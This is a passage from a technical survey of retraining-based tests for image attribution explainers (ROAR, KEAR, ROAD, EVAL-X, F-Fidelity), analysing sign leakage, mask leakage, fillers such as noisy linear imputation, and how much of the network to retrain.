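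KEAR also has less room to separate explainers on ImageNet. Keeping a random tenth of the pixels gives 63.60% accuracy and keeping the whole image gives 76.68%, so even an excellent explainer can beat random selection by only about 13 points. With half the pixels kept, random selection reaches 69.18%, and the five explainers in the table are within 0.7 points of one another. On Birdsnap, where a random tenth of the pixels gives only 37.24%, twelve explainers range from 48% to 65%. Hooker and colleagues' verdict therefore seems fair for ImageNet but too harsh for KEAR in general.

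### How the leak flatters the explainer

A more serious objection is that the choice of features can still reveal the class. In the earlier three-class example, the exact scores rank u highest in A images, v in B images and w in C images. If the evaluator keeps only the top-ranked shape, a retrained network can learn that u means A, v means B and w means C. Its accuracy is then 100%, compared with 44% when the evaluator keeps one position at random.

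No single shape contains that much information. On clean data, u appears in both A and B images, so seeing it only narrows the class to two. The evaluator made u a perfect sign of A by deleting it from every B image, where its score was negative. Keeping the same position in every image cannot leak anything, and would give 67% accuracy.

Sign leakage works the same way here as in ROAR, but it favours the explainer. In the earlier ten-class example, a feature occurs in 80% of class y\* and 40% of class y. Highest-first removal deletes it from y\* and makes it more informative about y. Lowest-first removal deletes it from y and raises its information about y\* from 0.22 to 0.33 bits. Cai and colleagues present KEAR as mitigating the distortion. It does prevent strongly negative features from surviving, but the removal still depends on the class.

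*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) calls an explanation "encoding" if its choice of which features to show adds information about the label beyond the values of those features. In one example, a, b and c are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals a 90% of the time if c is 1, and equals b 90% of the time if c is 0. The explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0.

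A network retrained on the one visible feature can copy its value and be right 90% of the time, the highest accuracy possible even with all three features. Without the information leaked by the selection, a or b alone gives 70%. KEAR would therefore give this explanation the best possible score, although it never includes c, which determines whether a or b matters. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR also gives it the best possible score, because the features that remain after the removal contain no information about the label.

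*Have We Learned to Explain?* gives an extreme example of how much leakage can inflate accuracy on real images. An explainer called L2X selected one pixel from each MNIST digit, and a network trained jointly with it recognised 96.0% of the digits from that pixel alone. A network trained on randomly masked images, which could not learn to infer the digit from the choice of pixel, recognised 11.4% from the same pixels. Joint training rewards L2X for encoding the digit in its selection. Gradient-based explainers are not trained this way and probably leak less, but nobody has measured how much of their accuracy in KEAR comes from the selection.

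### An explainer with every sign reversed

In the three-class example, keeping the shape ranked highest by the earlier explainer that gets every sign wrong leaves w in the A images, u in the B images and v in the C images. A retrained network again reaches 100%, so KEAR cannot distinguish this explainer from the correct one. Testing on the original network does distinguish them, because it classifies every image correctly when the shape is selected using the exact scores and misclassifies every image when the reversed scores are used.

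Reversing the signs of the scores reverses the ranking, so the top 10% of pixels in the reversed ranking are the bottom 10% in the original. These are the pixels that remain in ROAR at 90% removal. Cai and colleagues' ROAR accuracies on real images are therefore also the KEAR accuracies of explainers with reversed signs, and no new experiment is needed.

All nine of those accuracies were above the random line, so all nine reversed explainers would pass the keep test, though Integrated Gradients would pass only narrowly on STL-10. Reversing SmoothGrad's scores would raise its keep-test accuracy on that dataset from 62.71% to 65.85%. These results make it hard to accept Cai and colleagues' conclusion that high accuracy in KEAR confirms the direction of the scores.

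### Subtracting one direction from the other

Cai and colleagues suggest reading KEAR and ROAR together. They argue that an effective explainer's top-ranked pixels should give higher accuracy than its bottom-ranked ones. They leave this comparison for future work, but their results contain the necessary figures. The table shows the accuracy with the top 10% of pixels minus the accuracy with the bottom 10%, in percentage points.

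| Dataset | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +5.5 | +8.0 | +2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.5 | −0.7 | +4.3 |
| STL-10 | −1.7 | −3.1 | +11.3 |

Reversing the sign of every score would swap the pluses and minuses, so this difference, unlike KEAR alone, is sensitive to direction. Integrated Gradients passes on all three datasets, while the raw gradient and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST. Their failure on photographs may be weak evidence about their quality, because a negative gradient is not in itself evidence against the class, and there is no strong reason to expect one end of their ranking to perform better than the other.

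*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* had introduced a similar score in 2021, under the name DiffROAR:

DiffROAR(A, k) = PredPower(top k) − PredPower(bottom k)

A is the explainer, and k is the share of features the evaluator keeps. PredPower is the best accuracy a given type of network can reach from those features alone. The evaluator estimates it by retraining once on the top-ranked features and once on the bottom-ranked ones, with all other features set to zero. A random ranking has an expected score of 0.

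Unlike KEAR, the paper ranks pixels by the magnitude of the gradient of the predicted class's logit, so the lowest-ranked pixels have gradients near zero instead of strongly negative ones. A negative DiffROAR score therefore means that the pixels scored as irrelevant are more useful than those scored as important.

DiffROAR was negative for ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever the evaluator kept less than 40% of the pixels. It was positive for a simple network on photographs of house numbers. Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image scored considerably better than ordinary ones. Ranking by magnitude ignores signs, so the negative scores are further evidence that sign leakage is not the only reason gradients do badly in retraining tests.

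The paper attributes these scores to the feature leakage between images mentioned earlier. Its theorem concerns artificial inputs made of blocks. In each input, one randomly chosen block in the first half contains the class signal, and the second half contains only noise. The gradient of an idealised network is equally large on every block in the first half and zero on every block in the second.

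This makes the gradient imprecise, but it should not make DiffROAR negative. With ten blocks, the top-ranked block would contain the signal in a fifth of the inputs, which allows an accuracy of about 60%. The bottom-ranked block would never contain it, so accuracy would be 50%. Something else must have contributed to the negative scores on photographs, perhaps the shape of the kept areas.

### The area between two curves

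Cai and colleagues summarise each explainer with a different combination, the area between two curves. One curve is for keeping the pixels with the highest signed scores, and the other is for removing those with the largest absolute scores first. Both cover nine levels, from 10% to 90% of pixels removed, and use networks with only the last layer retrained. The table gives the average gap between the curves over the nine levels on ImageNet, in percentage points, which is nearly equivalent to the area.

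| Explainer | ResNet-50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 3.2 | −5.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.9 | 3.7 |

An explainer can have a positive area and still fail in one direction. On ResNet-50, keeping the half of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranks highest gives 31.85% accuracy, while keeping a random half gives 38.11%. SmoothGrad is worse than random in the keep test at every level up to 60% removal. Its area is positive only because magnitude-first removal lowers accuracy even further. Cai and colleagues want an effective explainer's curves to lie on opposite sides of the random line, and the area alone doesn't show whether they do.

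### Which leaks a difference cancels

Subtracting two accuracies cancels a leak only if the leak raises both by the same amount, which rarely happens, as the three-class example shows. The table gives each evaluation score for the exact attribution scores, the same attribution scores with reversed signs, and a random ranking. As before, a removed shape looks the same as an absent one.

| Score | Exact | Reversed | Random |
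|---|---|---|---|
| KEAR, one position kept | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Top minus bottom by signed score, one kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DiffROAR, one kept | 67 points | 67 points | 0 |
| DiffROAR, two kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEAR minus magnitude-first removal, one left | 67 points | 67 points | 0 |

With signed scores, both ends of the ranking leak the class completely, so the leaks cancel. No other signal remains, so a perfect explainer gets the same score as a random one.

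With one position kept, DiffROAR compares a leaky selection with an empty image, so the leak inflates the score. With two positions kept, the top-ranked pair is the complete evidence and legitimately gives 100%. The bottom-ranked pair leaves w in the A images, u in the B images and v in the C images, which also gives 100% because of the leak. Here the leak lowers the explainer's score to 0. The leak also inflates the gap between the keep and magnitude-removal curves, because it affects only the keep curve.

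The effect of redundancy does not cancel either. With the two blood pressure readings, accuracy is high whether the evaluator keeps the first reading or removes it, so the difference between the two accuracies is close to 0 even though the explainer correctly identified the reading that the model uses.

Mask leakage cancels only in a special case. If the evaluator keeps exactly half the features and uses the same ranking for both directions, the two masks are opposites, so they contain the same information about the class. If the evaluator keeps any other fraction, the amounts can differ. Even at one half, the same information may raise the two accuracies by different amounts. If the masks alone identify the class, both accuracies are 100% and the difference is 0, however good the explainer is.

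## Filling removed features so that the mask cannot be read

Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right side of a photograph. A good explainer gives the object's pixels the highest scores. If the evaluator paints those pixels grey, the grey patch is on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A retrained network can then classify every image from the position of the patch. Accuracy doesn't fall even though the object is gone, so on the usual reading of ROAR the explainer has failed.

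The example comes from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, in which Rong, Leemann and colleagues analyse mask leakage, the information that the pattern of removed positions gives about the class. *Have We Learned to Explain?* had described a similar effect a year earlier for explainers that learn to select features.

Mask leakage can improve an explainer's result in a keep test. Rong and colleagues imagine an explainer that removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. Its scores are worthless as an explanation, but it gets the best possible result on KEAR because a retrained network can recognise the class from the position of the filled strip.

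### An identity for the leak

Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image with the filler in place. The information that M and x′ together contain about C can be added up in two ways, starting with the mask or starting with the image:

I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Rearranging gives the identity that Rong and colleagues use:

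I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information available to the retrained network, which largely determines its accuracy. The right side contains the feature information, the mask information and a term called the mitigator, which is the information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image.

In the left-right example, the feature information is 0, and the mask information is 1 bit if both sides are equally common. With a grey patch, the altered image reveals the mask, so the mitigator is 0 and the retrained network has 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filler instead continues the background so well that the patch is invisible, the altered image gives no clue to the side, and learning the mask would supply the full bit. The mitigator is then 1, so the network has 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

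The mitigator is zero whenever the filler is recognisable. One can then reconstruct the mask from the altered image, so the mask adds no information about the class beyond what that image already contains. A value reserved for missing pixels is the easiest filler to recognise. The average colour is nearly as easy, because few pixels in a photograph match it exactly in all three channels.

The number of bits determines the best possible accuracy only to within a range. For two equally common classes, Rong and colleagues show that the best possible classifier with I bits of information has an accuracy between (1 + I)/2 and a, where a is the value of at least one half for which h(a) = 1 − I. Here h is the uncertainty function from the proof of Theorem 1. With half a bit, the best possible accuracy is therefore between 75% and 89%.

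### The three-class example with a visible filler

The earlier calculations for the shapes u, v and w assumed that a removed shape looks like an absent one. Suppose the evaluator instead covers each removed position with a grey box. Magnitude-first removal of two shapes puts boxes over u and w in A images, over u and v in B images, and over v and w in C images. The boxed pair differs for each class, so a retrained network reaches 100% accuracy although no shape is left.

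With random removal, the one uncovered position contains a shape two times out of three, which leaves two possible classes. Otherwise it is empty, which identifies the class because only one class lacks that shape. The accuracy is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1, or 67%.

| Order of removal, two positions removed | Grey boxes | Removed looks like absent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-first | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude-first | 100% | 33% |
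| Random | 67% | 44% |

When the features with the largest score magnitudes are removed first, the exact scores look worse than random if the filler leaves the boxes visible and better than random if it hides them, even though nothing else has changed.

Hiding the filler also moves the random line, even though a random mask contains no information about the class. The network can't distinguish a covered position from an empty one, so it loses some of the information that uncovered positions would otherwise provide. In the identity, the feature information is 0.92 bits, the mask information is 0 and the mitigator is 0.53, which leaves 0.39. Retrained accuracies are therefore comparable only with a random line that uses the same filler.

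### What masks revealed on CIFAR-10

Rong and colleagues measured both factors behind the leak in 2022, using a ResNet-18 that classified 84.5% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They tested eight explainers: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and combined separately with SmoothGrad, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad.

Among networks trained on the masks alone, without any pixel values, the best reached almost 80% accuracy, using masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad. A small network with three convolutional layers was then trained to decide, for each pixel of an altered image, whether it was original or filled in. This network made almost no errors when the filler was the average colour of the dataset.

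Rong and colleagues infer that the remaining pixel values hardly matter for the evaluation. This goes further than their experiments show, because a network that can classify images by their masks won't necessarily do so when it also has pixels. Changing only the filler gives a more direct estimate of the mask's effect on the evaluation.

### Noisy linear imputation

A good filler must be hard to recognise and must not restore what the evaluator removed. *IBO* (2024), a paper on evaluating explanations for microscope images of tissue, compares several common fillers. Black and average-colour fillers discard the removed values. Values drawn at random from the image's pixel intensities look more realistic but can still leave artefacts. A blurred copy of the image preserves its overall structure, but the blur is computed from the removed pixels, so it obscures their values without discarding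 them.

The filler that Rong and colleagues propose, noisy linear imputation, uses only the surviving pixels:

1. For each removed pixel, write an equation that sets its value to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four neighbours that share a side with it have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones have a weight of 1/12 each.
2. Insert the values of the surviving neighbours. Any removed neighbours remain as unknowns.
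3. Solve all the equations together, separately for each colour channel.
4. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each solution.

Averaging works because neighbouring pixels have similar values. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between pixels that share a side and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours.

A removed pixel whose neighbours all survived can be filled directly from their brightnesses. If the four adjacent neighbours have brightnesses of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, they contribute 2.4/6, or 0.40. If the four diagonal ones have brightnesses of 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, they contribute 1.8/12, or 0.15. The solution is the sum of the two contributions, 0.55, and noise of −0.04 would change it to 0.51.

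If two removed pixels a and b are side by side, each appears in the other's equation. Suppose the surviving neighbours contribute 0.52 to a and 0.38 to b. Then a = 0.52 + b/6 and b = 0.38 + a/6, which gives a = 0.60 and b = 0.48. At the border of the image, the code by Leemann (2022) drops the missing neighbours and scales up the remaining weights. A corner pixel therefore takes 2/5 of its value from each of its two adjacent neighbours and 1/5 from its diagonal one.

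The noise is necessary because a network could easily detect a pixel that exactly equals the weighted average of its neighbours. Leemann's code sets the noise to 0.01 by default, a tenth of the value in the original paper, so an evaluator has to change it to reproduce the paper's setting.

The small detection network made far more errors with this filler than with the average colour. It did even worse on images completed by a generative network, which is trained to fill gaps with realistic content. But the generative network sometimes added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's body, and it left artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. Rong and colleagues preferred the linear method, which also needs less computation and no training.

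### What the new filler changed

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, for Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad after highest-first removal.

| Pixels removed | Average colour, retrained | Noisy linear, retrained | Average colour, original network | Noisy linear, original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.94 | 69.72 | 44.06 | 67.66 |
| 50% | 74.95 | 67.52 | 14.67 | 45.63 |
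| 90% | 65.18 | 60.37 | 10.90 | 24.55 |

The new filler lowered retrained accuracy by 5 to 7 points at these levels. This is a rough estimate of how much the visible filler had contributed, and it is probably too low because noisy linear imputation doesn't hide the mask completely. The drop is still much smaller than one might expect from a mask-only accuracy of almost 80%.

The effect on the ranking of the explainers was larger. Rong and colleagues ranked the eight explainers at each level of removal. They then compared the rankings from different tests using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

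| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-first and lowest-first, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-first and lowest-first, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained and not retrained, highest-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and not retrained, lowest-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the average colour as filler, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst of the four Integrated Gradients variants under highest-first removal and the best under lowest-first removal. With noisy linear imputation, it was the best under both removal orders.

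Rong and colleagues suggest that mask leakage may cause much of the disagreement between the two removal orders. Their generative filler hid the mask better than the linear method did, but it produced less agreement between the orders, with a correlation of 0.32 after retraining and −0.07 without retraining. If only hiding the mask mattered, the generative filler should have produced the best agreement. Perhaps the details it invented lowered the agreement.

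The results on Food-101, which has larger photographs of dishes, are also mixed. Noisy linear imputation raised the correlation between the two orders from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining but lowered it from 0.32 to −0.03 without it. Rong and colleagues point out that the explainers' curves are often so close on this dataset that small differences can change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because an explainer can be better at identifying irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

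### ROAD, a test without retraining

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the rankings once the filler was better. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), ranks the pixels of each test image, replaces the chosen share using noisy linear imputation, and measures the original network's accuracy. Evaluating one explainer on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

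The rankings with and without retraining are similar, but the accuracies can differ widely. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies of the original and retrained networks differ by 2 points at 10% removal and by 36 points at 90%. Part of the fall in ROAD accuracy at high levels of removal comes from images that are still unlike those the network was trained on, so a low accuracy there doesn't mean that little information is left. On Food-101, the correlation between the retrained and unretrained rankings was 0.81 for both removal orders, which supports skipping retraining more strongly than the Food-101 results support the claim that the removal orders are consistent.

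Without retraining, no network trains on the altered images, so none can learn what a patch's position indicates. The filler only has to keep the images similar enough to real ones for the original network to handle. Sign leakage also disappears, because the original network still counts the negative features against the correct class.

ROAD was still in use in 2026, when Kim and colleagues applied it to ten explainers on ImageNet, using three networks. They subtracted the result for highest-first removal from the result for lowest-first removal, so a larger gap is better. Their own explainer, Spectral Integrated Gradients, came first on all three networks, with gaps between 0.27 and 0.31, and Blur Integrated Gradients came second. These two also led in a test that measured the network's confidence as pixels were added or deleted. Below them, the rankings differed between the two tests. The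 explainer SAMP fell from third place to eighth on ResNet-18 and from fifth to last on VGG16.

Kim and colleagues probably filled removed features using noisy linear imputation, since they averaged over three random seeds that control the imputer's noise. They call this filler a "fixed imputer", which could be mistaken for a constant colour. In their separate ROAR test on CIFAR-10, they retrained with average values as filler, and mask leakage may have influenced that result.

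Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, also includes ROAD. By default, it adds noise of 0.01 and ranks pixels by signed score, so an evaluator who wants to remove the pixels with the largest magnitudes first has to switch on absolute values. The toolkit restricts the test to images because averaging neighbours makes little sense for words or for the columns of a medical record.

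### Why a filler cannot stop sign leakage

In the three-class example, highest-first removal gives 100% accuracy with either filler, because the retrained network needs only the surviving shape.

The identity counts this sign leakage as mask information. The mask information is 1.58 bits, because each class loses a different pair of shapes. The feature information is 0, because the mask already determines the class. The mitigator is also 0, even with a perfectly hidden filler, because the surviving shape reveals the class and therefore the mask. So a large value for mask information does not prove that the retrained network uses the filled positions.

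Rong and colleagues want the altered image and the mask to be nearly independent. They concede that complete independence is generally impossible if both depend on the class. When a ranking leaves different features in place for different classes, no filler can make the image and the mask nearly independent.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows a related problem in film reviews. It builds fake explanations by selecting words typical of the class a network predicted, without examining how the network uses them. It then tests them with a separate evaluation model meant to expose explanations that encode the prediction. The test did not flag the fake explanations when 10 to 100 words were selected, because accuracy stayed within the 10% margin that the paper allows before it counts an explanation as encoding. A better filler for the missing words would not have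 helped, because the class was recognisable from the selected words themselves.

Ranking by magnitude doesn't hide the mask, so an evaluator who retrains needs both a ranking that removes negative features and a filler that hides the mask.

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this matters in practice. With noisy linear imputation, a retrained network still reached 60% accuracy from the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels. Strongly negative pixels may be one reason, and redundancy could be another. The experiment has no random-ranking baseline to help separate the two.

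Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad come close to the combined remedy, since they have no negative scores. When Rong and colleagues applied them to Integrated Gradients with the new filler and retrained, both did worse than the signed versions in both removal orders, at least up to 50% removal. Hooker and colleagues had found the reverse on ImageNet. The filler can't fully explain this difference, because plain Integrated Gradients also outperformed both under highest-first removal when the filler was the average colour. The advantage of unsigned explainers evidently also depends on the dataset and the network.

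### Should the filler match the baseline?

Cai and colleagues object to improved fillers for a different reason. They argue that if the evaluator replaces a feature with anything other than the explainer's baseline, the test no longer measures the change that the score describes. They especially criticize generative fillers, which give the evaluator less control over what replaces a feature.

In the four-pixel classifier, pixel 1 has a score of 2 and pixel 2 a score of 0.5 relative to a black baseline. Suppose a filler based on the surroundings gives pixel 1 a value of 0.9 and pixel 2 a value of 0. Replacing pixel 1 then lowers the output by only 0.2, while replacing pixel 2 lowers it by 0.5. The test therefore makes the order of the scores look wrong, even though they are exactly right relative to black.

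The objection is sound for a single explainer with a clear baseline, but it is harder to apply when comparing explainers. Raw gradients and SmoothGrad have no baseline, so a filler that matches the baseline of Integrated Gradients gives that method an advantage. Cai and colleagues use such a filler, which may contribute to the strong results of Integrated Gradients in their experiments. Matching every explainer would require several fillers, each with its own random line, and the accuracies would no longer be directly comparable. In photographs, a matching black filler is also easy to recognise, so it reintroduces mask leakage.

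Black is also not necessarily the right definition of absence. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that defining absence is complicated, and assume a perfect absent state in their proof of Theorem 2. Kim and colleagues measured how much the choice matters for Integrated Gradients, using 500 ImageNet photographs and the test based on adding and deleting pixels. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. These results support the premise that scores depend heavily on the baseline, but also suggest that an evaluator could reduce the mismatch by changing the baseline instead of the filler. A blurred copy, for example, is usually closer than black to an average of neighbouring pixels.

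In the ROAD results of Kim and colleagues, Spectral Integrated Gradients won despite the mismatch between its black baseline and the filler. It beat Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blurred image. The mismatch may still have lowered other explainers by a few places in the ranking. To check, an evaluator can run the test once with the baseline as filler and once with noisy linear imputation, each with its own random line, and compare the order of the explainers.

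## Deciding how much of the model to retrain

The surviving features may still identify the class even if a filler hides the mask completely. This raises accuracy only if a network learns which class those features indicate, and how much it can learn depends on how much of it the evaluator retrains. The table shows this for the three-class example when one of the three positions remains and a removed shape looks the same as one that was never there.

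| Network that classifies the altered images | Highest-first removal | Magnitude-first removal | Random removal | Top-ranked shape kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, not retrained | 0% | 33% | 44% | 100% |
| Retrained for each ranking | 100% | 33% | 44% | 100% |
| Trained once on random masks | 50% | 33% | 44% | 50% |

Within each column, the images are the same and only the network changes. After highest-first removal, retraining alone raises accuracy from 0% to 100%. That column also gives the keep-test results for the explainer with every sign reversed. Of the three networks, only the original can be used to tell that explainer from the exact scores.

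The network in the last row trains on images with random shapes missing, before anyone applies an explainer, so it cannot learn that a particular explainer leaves u only in A images. It sees a lone u equally often in A and B images and therefore assigns both classes the same probability. Its 50% accuracy is still above the random line because the remaining position always contains a shape. The 50% is based on the network choosing at random between equally likely classes. If it always classified a lone u as A, v as B and w as C, it would do just as well in training but score 100% when the top shape is kept and 0% after highest-first removal. Average log-likelihood is a safer measure here because it doesn't depend on how the network breaks ties.

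### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

Cai and colleagues propose two tests between full retraining and none. KAFT, short for "keep and fine-tune", works as follows:

1. Compute signed scores for a sample of the training images and for the test images.
2. Keep the highest-scored pixels and replace the rest with the filler.
3. Continue training the original network on the altered sample, starting from its existing weights.
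4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

KAFT-C does the same but retrains only the last layer, the classification head. Its counterpart |RAFT-C| removes pixels by magnitude, largest first, and also retrains only the head. The magnitude-first results for small datasets described earlier came from |RAFT-C|.

Full retraining took 30 epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST, 80 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on STL-10. KAFT uses 20% of the training images for 30 epochs, and KAFT-C uses 10% for 10 epochs. Cai and colleagues state that KAFT-C is 100 times faster than KEAR when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs. With their actual settings, KAFT-C processes 30 times fewer training images than full retraining on MNIST, 80 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 300 times fewer on STL-10.

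These factors exclude the computation needed for the scores, which falls much less because every test image still needs an explanation. On CIFAR-10, KAFT-C needs scores for 15,000 images instead of 60,000. If Integrated Gradients takes 50 gradient calculations per image, and each takes about as much computation as one training step on one image, total computation falls about ninefold for a single level of removal. With nine levels, it falls about thirtyfold because the evaluator can reuse the scores.

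### What the last layer can learn

The next table gives accuracy in percent when only 10% of the pixels remain.

| Dataset and pixels kept | Full retraining | KAFT | KAFT-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 78.62 | 55.95 | 32.87 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 98.99 | 98.95 | 96.47 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 63.34 | 42.17 | 19.12 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 83.86 | 69.99 | 31.57 |
| STL-10, random | 60.19 | 33.86 | 15.30 |
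| STL-10, Integrated Gradients | 71.99 | 42.57 | 36.26 |

A network given a random tenth of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images reaches 63% or 19% accuracy, depending on how much of the network is retrained on them. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) object to tests that rely on a trained learner because the result depends on both the content of the explanation and the capacity of the learner, and two explanations can swap ranks when the learner changes. Their own test, for tabular data, fits only a constant. It adds up the effects that an explanation assigns to each feature and checks how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new data.

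Limiting the retraining can make explainers easier to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients leads SmoothGrad by 0.4 points with full retraining and by 7.7 points with KAFT-C. On MNIST, the lead grows from 1.7 to 22.3 points.

However, the purpose of retraining was to adapt the network to damaged images, and a frozen network has not adapted. With a random 90% of the pixels removed from ImageNet photographs, Hooker and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with full retraining. Cai and colleagues retrained only the head of the same type of network and got 12.98%. The comparison is rough because the fillers may differ, but retraining the head seems to recover only about a fifth of the accuracy that full retraining does. Much of a low KAFT-C accuracy may therefore come from distribution shift rather than missing information.

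### Features that the original network ignored

Freezing the hidden layers mainly helps when features are redundant. In the earlier example of the two blood pressure readings, a fully retrained model switches to the second reading once the first is gone. If the frozen layers don't encode the second reading, a retrained head can't use it. Accuracy then falls, as it should, because the original model relied on the first reading.

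The protection is incomplete because hidden layers may pass on information that the original head didn't use. It is also weaker against sign leakage than against redundancy. The network uses any feature that has a correct negative score, so the hidden layers must pass on some information about it, and a retrained head can learn to use that information differently. In the three-class network, the head is the whole network, so retraining it after highest-first removal again gives 100%.

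An evaluator who retrains only the head therefore still has to choose a suitable removal order. Cai and colleagues don't report results for highest-first removal with a frozen network, so their results don't show how much freezing reduces sign leakage on real images.

### Recomputing the scores after each round

Another way to deal with redundancy is to let the network find the substitute and then remove that too. Madsen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, call this procedure Recursive ROAR:

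1. Score the words of every text and mask the top 10%.
2. Retrain the model on the masked texts.
3. Compute new scores with the retrained model and mask the next 10%, leaving the earlier masks in place.
4. Repeat until every word is masked, recording accuracy after each round.

In the blood pressure example, the first round removes the first reading. The retrained model relies on the second reading, so a good explainer now ranks that one highest. The next round removes it, and accuracy falls. Madsen and colleagues also repeated the artificial-data experiment of Hooker and colleagues, in which four features contain overlapping information about the class, using the weights of a linear model as scores. Recursive ROAR matched the ideal removal order exactly, while ordinary ROAR did worse. On health records of possible diabetes patients, the raw gradient beat random removal only with the recursive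 version.

Recursion also stops sign leakage in the three-class example. After the first round, A images contain only w, and the retrained network uses w as evidence for A. Since w now has a positive score, the second round removes it and leaves every image empty. Accuracy is still 100% after the first round but falls to 33% after the second, below the 44% for random removal.

Masking in smaller steps catches substitutes sooner but requires many more training runs. With RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, the score was 65% after Integrated Gradients chose 10% of a diabetes record, about 51 words or word pieces, to mask in one step. The score was 55% after masking only ten words or word pieces, one at a time with retraining after each.

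The scores in later rounds also no longer describe the original model, because they are computed for a newly trained one each time. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that retraining evaluates an explainer for a type of model, not for one trained model.

### Training once on random masks

*Have We Learned to Explain?* introduces EVAL-X, a test that uses a network trained once on randomly masked inputs. Training hides each feature with probability one half, independently of the input. With enough data and capacity, the network learns how likely each class is given any set of visible features. The evaluator then shows the network the features an explainer selected, and can use the same network for every explainer.

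The theory does not account for how rarely random masks hide most of an image. If the masks hide each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit independently with probability 1/2, about 392 remain visible, with a standard deviation of 14. A test that keeps 10% of the pixels shows only 78, and the network will almost never have trained on so few, so distribution shift returns at high levels of removal. The evaluator can avoid this by first drawing the share of hidden pixels at random for each mask, so that training covers every level.

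In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) instead limit how many features they remove. They fine-tune a copy of the original network on inputs with up to 10% of the features removed at random. To test an explainer, they remove a random half of the features it ranks highest, but never more than 10% of the whole input. They repeat the draw 50 times per input and average the loss of accuracy. In an image of 1,000 pixels, testing the top 100 means removing 50, and testing the top 300 means removing 100. A second measure does the same with the features outside the top group.

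Fine-tuning makes a large difference for photographs. On CIFAR-100, removing a random 10% of the pixels lowered the accuracy of a small ResNet from 73.23% to 41.81%, while the fine-tuned copy stayed at 72.97%. On short film reviews, the same amount of masking lowered one network's accuracy by only about three points without fine-tuning, so Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests there. They also found that heavier masking during fine-tuning makes the copy more robust but lowers its agreement with the original network, so they use a moderate share such as 10%.

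For two explainers on a dataset of small photographs, F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds and ROAR 7,378. Each additional explainer adds about 3,700 seconds to ROAR and 550 to F-Fidelity, so the gap widens.

Like EVAL-X, *F-Fidelity* still tests a network that is not quite the one being explained. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, remove this difference by including masked texts when they first fine-tune RoBERTa for a task. The deployed model can then handle masked inputs itself, so the evaluator needs no second network. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets. The method is less helpful for explaining a model that is already in use, because changing its training produces a different model.

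### Explanations designed to pass EVAL-X

Training an evaluator on random masks prevents it from learning an explainer's code, but the explainer can still exploit what the evaluator has learned. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia and colleagues did this in two ways with film reviews.

When their fake explanations contained ten words typical of the predicted class, the evaluator classified 83.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full texts. The evaluator's accuracy was 92.4% with 100 words but only 61.5% with one, so this method needs several words to succeed.

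The other method searches each review for a single word that makes the evaluator predict the desired class. With access to the evaluator, this reproduces the original model's accuracy exactly. To choose words without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator with different random seeds and combined their votes. The real evaluator reached 84% accuracy on the words chosen this way.

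The typical words contain evidence about the class, so EVAL-X correctly scores them as predictive, but it does not test whether the original model used them. This weakness matters most when someone optimises an explainer for the test, and ordinary gradient-based explainers are not built that way. The three-class example still has a milder version of this problem. Keeping the top shape gives 50% for both the exact and the reversed scores, because the two shapes are equally good evidence.

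### Head-only retraining on ImageNet

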